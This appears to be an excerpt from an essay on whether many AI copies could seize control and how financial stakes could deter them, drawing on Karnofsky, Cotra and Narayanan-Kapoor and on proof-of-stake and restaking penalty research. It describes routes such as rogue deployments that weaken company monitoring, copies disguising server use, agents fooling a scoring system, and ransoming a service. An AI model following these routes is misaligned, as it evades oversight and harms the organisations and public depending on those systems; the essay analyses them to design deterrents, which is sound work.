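Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this case in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more.

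Karnofsky considered the objection that people could switch off the servers. He replied that the copies might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. He also doubted that competition between AI companies would protect anyone if the AI systems coordinated across companies. But he assumed for the sake of argument that they would coordinate and try to take over. The estimate is about numbers and resources, but the teams of agents that blocked one another's changes to a game show that more copies don't always get more done.

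People could also use AI copies to seize power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, whom advanced AI could replace. It says heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup. Soldiers and officials can refuse to go along, as the users of a captured blockchain can, so a coup that needed fewer of them would be harder to stop.

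Stakes would do little here, because the instances might be obeying the person who had posted the money. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that this person would have to trust the AI systems, which would make it easy for the systems to take power for themselves.

In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, described a more gradual route. She expected that within six months, agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", copies that keep running inside an AI company without its permission. These copies could weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, they might gain control of the company, and then of governments and armed forces that depended on its systems. Cotra considered this plausible but did not predict a takeover within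 six months.

On this route, the copies would disable the means of detecting defection before they controlled anything as valuable as a government, so the expected penalty could fall well before the gain became large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

### The case that institutions would prevent it

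In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take an opposing view, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes their distinction between capability and power. On this view, AI systems could become very good at many tasks while people and organisations kept the power to decide what those systems were allowed to do.

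Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They favour many kinds of defence and want more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives biological attacks as an example. An attacker who gets instructions from an AI model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and defenders can intervene as the attacker seeks each one. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer several defences to a single barrier, such as restricting access to advanced models, which one technical breakthrough could defeat.

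It also concedes that slow adoption offers little protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences. Temporary control of a single service is therefore quite believable, even if control of a whole country is not.

The protection gained from having several defences depends on whether they fail together. If an attack must pass five defences, each with an independent 10% chance of letting it through, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If all five rely on copies of the same model and fail together, it succeeds once in ten. Karnofsky's argument is strongest in the second case, because he imagines that the AI systems people turn to for help might be on the attackers' side. The institutional argument is strongest where defences also include people, physical barriers and unrelated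 software.

### What would change their minds?

Both sides see the July 2026 intrusion as support for their views. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, stress that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. Cotra replies, in effect, that the agents were trying to fool an automated scoring system and weren't trying hard to hide from people, and that they could easily have been more secretive if they had focused on human investigators.

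Kapoor and Narayanan expect small, visible failures to give society time to respond before larger ones. A catastrophe without such warnings, or a series of warnings that companies ignored, would be strong evidence against this view. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at skills such as hacking. They now consider AI-driven cyberattacks an urgent risk.

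Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of rapid self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Better papers would be evidence that the agents could improve AI without much human help. But taking control of a server requires different skills, so agents that write poor papers might still be able to do it.

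Cotra would be most worried by evidence of another large jump in how many agents cooperate, how long their plans last and how well they deceive people. Her six-month forecast runs to about the end of February 2027. If nobody has found a rogue deployment by then, there may be none, or one may be well hidden. Karnofsky's comparison with revolutions has the same problem, since rebels may behave well until they see a chance to win.

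Researchers could get clearer evidence by asking groups of different sizes to set up a hidden deployment in a replica of a company's systems, then measuring how often the monitors caught them and how long it took to remove them. If larger groups stayed hidden no longer than small ones, the case that many copies could take control would be weaker. If larger groups could disable the monitors, stakes that depended on those monitors would do little to deter defection.

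### Holding one service to ransom

A group can profit from control without taking over a country or keeping what it has captured. If it shuts down one service and demands payment to restore it, the gain may be large, but it is limited by what the victim would pay. A rational victim should pay no more than the loss it expects to avoid:

maximum ransom = q × L × d

Here L is the loss per day, d is the number of days the victim would need to restore the service on its own, and q is the chance that paying brings the service back immediately. Suppose an outage costs a payment company $5 million a day, recovery from backups takes 20 days and q is 80%. The maximum is then $80 million. If the company could recover in two days, the maximum would be $8 million, so better backups reduce both the harm and the gain.

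An estimate has to include anyone else who might pay, such as a government worried about hospitals or wages. It also has to allow for harm that payment doesn't prevent, since Change Healthcare's parent company paid a ransom and still lost far more than the ransom itself.

Ethereum has a defence against similar partial control. Attackers with just over a third of the stake can stop the chain from finalising blocks, the step that makes transactions practically irreversible. But the software gradually drains the stakes of validators that fail to vote with the majority, until those validators hold less than a third of the total stake and the chain can finalise blocks again. The attackers lose money throughout, and need a ransom or a bet against ether's price to profit.

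If someone else holds the stakes, a group that has captured one service can't cancel the penalty, but it can demand cancellation as part of the ransom. Suppose the group behind the $80 million demand has posted $100 million. If the forfeited money would go to the victim, cancelling the forfeiture would cost the victim more than the $80 million it could save, so the victim should refuse. The group could get at most $80 million, leaving it at least $20 million worse off.

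If the forfeited money would instead be destroyed, as on Ethereum, cancelling the forfeiture would cost the victim nothing. The group could then demand both the $80 million and the return of its stakes. To prevent this, the stakes could be held by someone who doesn't depend on the captured service and has no power to waive the penalty.

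## How large must stakes be in each case, and can the figure be estimated?

Suppose every defector is certain to forfeit its stake, and m defectors share their gain equally. Each one gets V(m)/m, so defecting doesn't pay if the stake is at least that much. But m could be any number from 1 up to n, the number of instances, and a stake that deters a thousand copies from defecting together may not deter ten of them. The stake therefore has to be at least

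the largest value of V(m)/m for any m from 1 to n

If defectors keep their gains but forfeit their stakes only with probability q, we have to divide this figure by q, so an even chance of escape doubles it.

Sharing the gain unequally doesn't change the rule, as long as instances join only when they expect to profit. If a group's stakes add up to more than its total gain, no division of the gain can give every member more than its stake. Someone who owned all the instances would also compare the total stakes with the total gain.

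When gains add up, each member's share, V(m)/m, equals V(1) for every group size, so a stake of V(1) is enough. The same stake is enough when gains level off, because a lone defector gets more than any member of a group. If V(m) grows as m^(3/2), as it did for the copies that held contracts on a share price, each member's share is √m times V(1). The stake must then be √n times V(1), where n is the size of the largest possible group. If it takes k instances to win a prize W and fewer get nothing, the share is largest in a group of k, so the stake must be W/k.

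The table applies the rule to 1,000 instances. V(1) is $10,000 in every row except the last, where it is zero. The S-shaped row uses the earlier target that holds $1,010,000.

| Case | Group with the largest V(m)/m | Stake per instance | Total stakes | Gain if all 1,000 defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Any | $10,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Saturating (total grows as √n) | 1 | $10,000 | $10 million | $316,000 |
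| S-shaped | 10 | $50,500 | $50.5 million | $1.01 million |
| Compounding (total grows as n^(3/2)) | 1,000 | $316,000 | $316 million | $316 million |
| Threshold of 50, prize of $100 million | 50 | $2 million | $2 billion | $100 million |

In the threshold case, the thousand instances must together post stakes worth twenty times the prize, because any fifty of them might be the ones that attack. Raising the threshold to a hundred would halve the total.

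In the saturating and threshold cases, a single owner could post much less by agreeing to lose one pooled sum if any of its instances defected. The pool would have to match only the largest total gain, which is $316,000 and $100 million respectively. Pooling saves nothing when gains add up or grow as n^(3/2). It would also be hard to arrange among a thousand separate firms, since each would be risking its money on other firms' instances.

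When gains compound, each new copy raises the stake that every other copy needs. Going from 1,000 copies to 4,000 doubles the stake per copy from $316,000 to $632,000, even for firms that have added no copies. At 5% interest, locking up $316,000 costs about $15,800 a year, compared with $500 for $10,000. Many tasks worth giving to an agent with a $10,000 stake wouldn't be worth it with a $316,000 stake.

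### Where voting thresholds come from

The closest formal research is on proof-of-stake blockchains, where the number of validators needed for an attack depends on the voting rule. The usual thresholds are a third or a half of the total stake.

The one-third threshold applies when messages can be delayed for an unknown time. Budish and colleagues explain it with three groups that hold equal stakes. Two are honest but can't reach each other, and the third is dishonest. Each honest group has to carry on without the other, because the system must keep working when a third of its participants are missing. The dishonest group then votes for one set of transactions with one honest group and for a conflicting set with the other, and the system confirms both.

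The one-half threshold applies when messages arrive on time but honest participants may go offline. Half of the participants must then be able to carry on if they hear nothing from the rest, so a dishonest half can build a separate record in secret and publish it later.

With n equal validators and a one-third threshold, k is n/3. The rule then gives a stake of 3W/n each, or 3W in total, so a prize of $1 billion requires $3 billion in stakes. A threshold of one half would lower the total to $2 billion, if the attackers did forfeit their stakes. But Budish and colleagues prove that where honest participants may go offline, no system can guarantee that attackers with half the resources are punished without also punishing honest participants. Someone who arrives after the attack can't tell which half was honest, so a rule that punished the dishonest half would punish the honest half if their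 roles were reversed.

### One stake behind several services

Restaking lets validators pledge the same stake to several services at once. Mamageishvili and Sudakov (2026), in *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake*, put the total stake in restaking schemes at more than $20 billion in January 2026. An AI agent that backed its promises to several clients with one stake would be in a similar position.

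Chitra and Pai (2024), in *How much should you pay for restaking security?*, give an example in which two attacks are profitable together but not separately. One operator has a stake of 1.1 and runs two services, each of which would yield 1 if attacked. Attacking either service alone loses 0.1, but attacking both gains 0.9, because the operator forfeits the stake only once. Anyone who checked the services one at a time would conclude that both were safe. If two operators ran one service each, with a stake of 1.1 apiece, no attack would pay.

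*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) covers larger networks, in which each service has its own value to an attacker and its own threshold. In one of its examples, three validators gain 4 by attacking four services and forfeit only 3.

In another example, an accident makes a safe network unsafe. Three validators each have a stake of 1, and each pair runs one service, so there are three services. Attacking a service yields 1 and requires everyone who runs it. If all three validators attack every service, they gain 3 and forfeit 3, so they make no profit. But if a software error wipes out one validator's stake, the other two can attack all three services, gaining 3 and forfeiting 2. If each validator had posted 1.5 instead, the remaining two would forfeit as much as they gained.

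Durvasula and Roughgarden prove how much a surplus of this kind helps. Suppose that for every possible attack, the attackers' stakes are at least 1 + γ times their gain. If a fraction ψ of all stakes then disappears, the total loss, including stakes forfeited in later attacks, stays below

(1 + 1/γ) × ψ

Let D be the stake lost in the accident, B the stake of those who attack afterwards, and G their gain. The attack is profitable only if G is greater than B. Before the accident, the attackers and the validators who lost their stakes could have attacked the same services together, so the surplus guarantees that (1 + γ)G is at most B + D. Since G is greater than B, (1 + γ)B < B + D, so B is less than D/γ. The total loss, D + B, is therefore less than (1 + 1/γ) times D. The same limit applies to several attacks in a row, because the paper shows that they are equivalent to one combined attack.

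With a surplus of 10%, losing 0.1% of the stakes can cause a total loss of at most 1.1%. With a surplus of 1%, the limit rises to 10.1%. With no surplus, a tiny accidental loss can lead to the loss of everything.

A surplus also covers small mistakes in estimating the gain, but not large ones. If stakes are 10% above the estimated gain, an attack still isn't worthwhile when the true gain is 9% higher than estimated. But a tester who assumes that gains add up when they really grow as n^(3/2) underestimates the gain from a hundred copies by a factor of ten.

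### Checking every combination

An auditor of a restaking network has to consider every set of services that someone might attack together, and thirty services form more than a billion sets. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (Bar-Zur and Eyal, 2025) proves that checking a network's safety is co-NP-complete, so no method can do it quickly for every large network unless P equals NP.

A much quicker test divides each service's value by its threshold, splits the result among the service's validators in proportion to their stakes, and requires each validator's stake to cover the sum of its shares across all its services. Every network that passes this test is safe, but some safe networks fail it. Mamageishvili and Sudakov show that sharing stakes saves no money in a network that passes, because its validators could divide the same money among the services and protect each one separately.

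Other safe networks do save money. In one of their examples, two validators have stakes of 2 each. The first runs a service worth 1, and both run a service worth 3 that only someone with more than half its stake can attack. If they attacked both services together, they would gain 4 and forfeit 4, and neither can profit alone. If the first validator set aside 1 for the smaller service, it would have only 1 left in the larger one. The second would then hold two thirds of the larger service's stake and could gain 3 by forfeiting 2. Keeping the services separate would therefore require at least 1 more in stakes.

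Sharing stakes across services can greatly reduce the total required. With n validators, protecting each service separately can require extra stakes of up to 2√n − 1 times the original total, or 19 times with a hundred validators. The paper gives examples in which the extra grows with √n. Even with sharing, the total stakes must at least equal the combined value of the services, because otherwise the validators could profit by attacking all the services together.

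A shared stake also exposes each service to the others' mistakes. Bar-Zur and Eyal consider services that wrongly take validators' stakes because of a bug or malice, and propose letting validators pledge only part of their stake to each service. When one service takes its part, the remaining stake goes toward covering the other pledges. In many of the networks they tested, this design withstood attacks better than existing ones. An agent's clients would face the same problem if one of them could make a false claim and use up the stake that protected the rest.

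### Attackers with diminishing returns

Durvasula and Roughgarden assume that attacking two services yields the sum of what each would yield alone. Chitra and Pai argue that real attackers get less. An attacker who has to buy stakes in several services pushes up the price of those stakes, just as the copies in the buy-back pushed up the share price. In Chitra and Pai's main model, attacking k services worth 1 each yields k^(1/p), where p is greater than 1. If p is 2, attacking four services yields 2 instead of 4.

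This doesn't protect the two services that share a stake of 1.1, because attacking both still yields 1.41 when p is 2. They would be safe only if returns diminished so fast that attacking both yielded less than 1.1, barely more than the yield from attacking one.

The benefit is greater in large networks. Chitra and Pai show that if S is the number of services, the loss after an accident can be kept to at most

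ψ + C/S^(1 − 1/p)

where C depends mainly on how large the services' values are compared with the validators' stakes. With p at 2, having four times as many services halves the second term. With p at 1, when gains simply add up, more services don't help at all.

The result also requires operators to respond to an attack by moving their stakes to weakened services. To attract these operators, services must pay rewards that grow with the size of the network. When p is 2, quadrupling the number of services roughly doubles the reward each service must pay.

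Bar-Zur and Eyal object to both assumptions. They prefer to plan for the worse case, in which returns don't diminish. They also point out that congestion or censorship on the blockchain could stop operators from moving their stakes in time. Diminishing returns seem even less certain for AI instances, which may already have access to their targets and so not need to buy anything.

None of these results covers targets that are worth more together than apart. Suppose one agent pays a company's invoices and another checks the payments against its bank statements. Corrupting only the first leads to quick discovery, and corrupting only the second yields nothing, but corrupting both could yield a great deal. A surplus based on the sum of the separate gains would be far too small.

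### Why the cost grows with the value at risk

In all of these models, protecting twice as much value takes about twice as much stake. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) argues that this is a basic weakness of security without law. In Bitcoin, for example, participants called miners compete for rewards by doing computational work. In recent years the rewards averaged about $36 million a day. Because anyone can join, miners spend about as much on the work as they earn from it. An attacker has to match that spending, so the rewards must stay large compared with what an attack would yield. If the value at risk doubles, so must the rewards. In some of Budish's scenarios, the required rewards would exceed the output of the world economy.

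Budish estimates that security becomes three to four orders of magnitude cheaper if an attacker also loses the capital used in the attack. A stake has this effect if attackers reliably forfeit it. Protecting $1 billion with $1 billion in stakes costs $50 million a year at 5% interest, and the stakes remain intact if nobody attacks. But protecting $2 billion still costs twice as much.

Law can do better because one police force and one court system can protect many places. A robber has to consider the bank's guards, the police who might arrive and the risk of prison, so the bank doesn't need enough guards to defeat every gang. Budish adds that police can protect many locations "as long as they are not all attacked simultaneously", but copies of one model might attack them all at once.

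Suppose investigators can prove at most a hundred cases of theft before the stakes are due back to their owners. If up to a hundred copies steal $10,000 each, stakes of $10,000 are enough. If a thousand steal on the same day, each has a 10% chance of forfeiting its stake, so each stake has to be $100,000. Defecting at the same time can therefore raise the required stake tenfold even when the gains only add up. Holding the stakes until investigators finish every case would bring the figure back to $10,000, though it would tie up honest owners' money for longer.

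### Penalties that rise with the number of offenders

Ethereum's penalties, which are heavier when many validators offend together, come in two parts. Under the current specification of Ethereum, an offender first loses 1/4096 of its stake. About 18 days later it pays a second penalty, called the correlation penalty:

penalty = B × min(3S, T) / T

Here B is the offender's stake, T is the total stake of all active validators, and S is the combined stake of all offenders caught between about 18 days before the offence and 18 days after it. For a validator with 32 ether, the penalty is 0.96 ether if the offenders hold 1% of the total stake, 9.6 if they hold 10%, and all 32 if they hold a third, which is also the threshold for getting conflicting blocks confirmed.

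These rules took effect on May 7, 2025 (Modali and Natale, 2025, *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*). Before that, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the stake, and rounding reduced small correlation penalties to zero (eth2book.info). According to the same guide, almost every offence so far had come from operators accidentally running the same validator on two machines. A lone mistake of this kind now carries an initial penalty of less than 0.01 ether, plus small penalties for missed votes. The heavy penalties are largely untested because validators haven't committed offences on a large scale.

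Below the one-third threshold, the group's combined penalty is 3S²/T, so doubling the group quadruples the penalty. The gain of the copies that hold contracts grows more slowly, as n^(3/2), but a penalty like Ethereum's starts so low that it does not easily match that gain.

If Ethereum's formula applied to the thousand instances in the compounding row of the table, each with a stake of $316,000, a lone defector would gain $10,000 and forfeit only about $950. Groups of up to 111 would still profit, and larger ones would lose money. If each defector forfeited its whole stake instead, no group of any size would profit. Penalties that rise with the number of defectors can't deter defection better than taking the whole stake every time, and they don't reduce the amount that instances have to lock up.

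Penalties that rise with the number of defectors are smaller for minor offences and mistakes. A penalty of $10,000 × √m for each of m defectors would match the gain at every group size. A copy that alone broke a commitment because of a software error would lose $10,000 instead of $316,000.

But investigators would have to count the defectors correctly. If they found only half, each defector they found would lose 29% too little and the rest would lose nothing. The group would forfeit about 35% of its gain, compared with at least 50% if everyone caught lost the full stake. Defectors could also avoid the higher rate by spreading their offences over time, although this would spoil any plan that required them to act together. No penalty can exceed the stake, so if the number of copies kept growing, the gain would eventually outgrow even a rising penalty.

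Rising penalties can also give people a reason to make their systems less alike. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a proposal for Ethereum, compares validators run by the same operator with randomly chosen ones that fail about as often. Validators with the same operator briefly failed together in 14.9 million cases, compared with 8.4 million for the random groups. It suggests charging more for missed votes when many validators miss them at once. In *EIP-7716*, dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024) formally propose such a penalty, which depends on how far the amount of stake offline exceeds its recent average, up to a cap.

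If AI stakes worked this way, a firm that chose a very popular model would risk a larger penalty, so it might choose a less common one. That would help only if the two models failed for different reasons, but the trading experiments by Ross and colleagues suggest that models from different companies often share errors.

### Estimating V(n) from small tests

All of these calculations need V(n) or something like it as an input. Durvasula and Roughgarden take the gains from an attack as given, and say that developing tools to estimate them is an important open problem.

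One approach would be to let 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies attack a replica of the target and record what they take. If the gains follow a power law, then

V(n) = V(1) × n^b

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results fall on a straight line with slope b. A slope of 1 means the gains add up, a lower slope means they level off, and a higher one means they compound. If the four groups took $10,000, $28,300, $80,000 and $226,000, the slope would be 1.5 and the forecast for a thousand copies would be $316 million.

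Small errors in the slope change the forecast greatly. A slope of 1.4 gives a forecast of $158 million, while 1.6 gives $631 million. If single runs typically differ from the average by a factor of two, testers need about eighty runs at each group size to estimate the slope to within 0.1. Even then, the stake for each of a thousand copies could be anywhere from $158,000 to $631,000.

A larger problem is that the slope may change as the group grows. In the S-shaped example, groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies would take $10,000, $38,800, $139,000 and $394,000. Extending the best-fitting slope of 1.77 to a thousand copies gives about $2.3 billion, but the target holds only $1.01 million.

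A threshold causes the opposite error. Suppose each copy can take $10,000 from its own employer, and any group of fifty or more can also take a single prize of $100 million.

| Instances | Forecast from tests of 1 to 8 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 32 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| 64 | $640,000 | $100.6 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $110 million |

The four tests fall exactly on a line with a slope of 1, so more runs at the same sizes would only make testers more confident in the wrong answer. The forecast implies a stake of $10,000, but fifty copies could gain $2.01 million each.

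Testers can find some thresholds by studying the target instead of the agents. A company's rules state how many approvals a payment needs, and a grid operator knows the size of its reserve. Testers could also give one agent the combined accounts and permissions of fifty to see whether that access is enough to take the $100 million. They could separately test whether fifty copies would manage to work together to take it.

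### Market data and simulations

For trading gains, market data can replace much of the testing. In the buy-back example, the range of Y found in Tokyo puts the group's maximum gain between $46,000 and $147,000. A 10% error in estimating the mispricing changes that maximum by about a third. For the fifty copies with contracts, the same range gives a gain of $2.5 million to $4.4 million.

These ranges are wide, but much narrower than the errors from extrapolating linearly from eight copies to a thousand. The estimates are least reliable in a crisis, when market depth can suddenly shrink. Blockchain pools are simpler to estimate, because anyone can look up how much they hold.

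Simulations could help estimate gains that depend on how agents react to one another. The Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that trading agents could amplify volatility by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). By October 2026 the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*). The next month its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

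The Bank is mainly concerned with volatility and liquidity. A stress test could estimate V(n) only if it also recorded what the agents gained and varied how many of them used the same model. Model developers could run similar tests, but Anderson found that they publish very few.

### Setting a stake without a forecast

A safe stake doesn't require a forecast if someone knows the most that any group could take. Call this amount H, and suppose testers have measured V(m) reliably for every group size up to t. A larger group has at least t + 1 members, so its gain per member can't exceed H/(t + 1). The stake is then large enough if it is at least as large as both

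- the highest V(m)/m in the tests
- H/(t + 1)

In the S-shaped example, H is $1.01 million. After tests of up to eight copies, the rule gives a stake of about $112,000, roughly twice the $50,500 needed. Tests of up to nineteen copies would lower the stake to exactly $50,500.

If tests of up to eight copies fail to win a $100 million prize with an unknown threshold, the stake is $11.1 million. If tests of up to 49 copies also fail, it could drop to $2 million. Larger tests therefore reduce the amount that honest users have to lock up, which gives developers and their customers a financial reason to run them.

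The tests have to bring out the copies' best performance, because a group that does badly in a test might do better later. H also has to be a real limit, such as an account balance or a cap on withdrawals that the copies can't change. If the prize is control of the system that enforces the stakes, there may be no such limit.
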